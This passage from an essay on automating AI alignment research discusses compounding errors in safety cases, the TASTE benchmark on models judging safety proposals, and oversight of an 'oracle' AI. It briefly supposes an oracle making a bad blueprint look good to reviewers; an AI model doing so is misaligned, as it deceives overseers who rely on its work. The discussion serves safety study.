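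Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this gap could lead to disaster even if no AI is secretly working against its developers. An automated research programme produces an overall estimate of whether the next AI is safe, and ordinary mistakes in hard-to-check work could make that estimate badly wrong. Suppose a safety case needs 50 findings and each is 98% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, there is only a 36% chance that all 50 are right. Reviewers who checked five findings at random would have about a 90% chance of seeing no error.

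### Who can judge a proposal?

Before anyone builds an oracle's design, someone has to decide whether it is promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models make this kind of judgment about proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers compared the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time.

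With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the model may have been doing little better than guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Models of that generation can settle famous mathematical problems, so skill at producing checkable answers doesn't seem to bring this kind of judgment with it.

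The test has weaknesses. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The score also measures agreement with people's preferences rather than whether the preferred experiment would have worked, so a model that disagreed might sometimes have been right.

The human figure is more worrying for this plan. Experienced researchers would agree only about three times in four on short proposals for ordinary experiments, even after the benchmark's makers had removed pairs that drew no strong opinions. An agent's blueprint would be longer and stranger, and the oracle that wrote it might be better than the researchers at making a bad idea look good.

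If people can't judge the blueprint, they can look at how the oracle produced it. *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes these two approaches and suggests using AI on the experimental part of the problem to improve both. For example, agents like those of Chen and colleagues could test ways of catching flawed research. People would plant the flaws, so they could score how well each method caught them. The results might not carry over to flaws introduced by an oracle.
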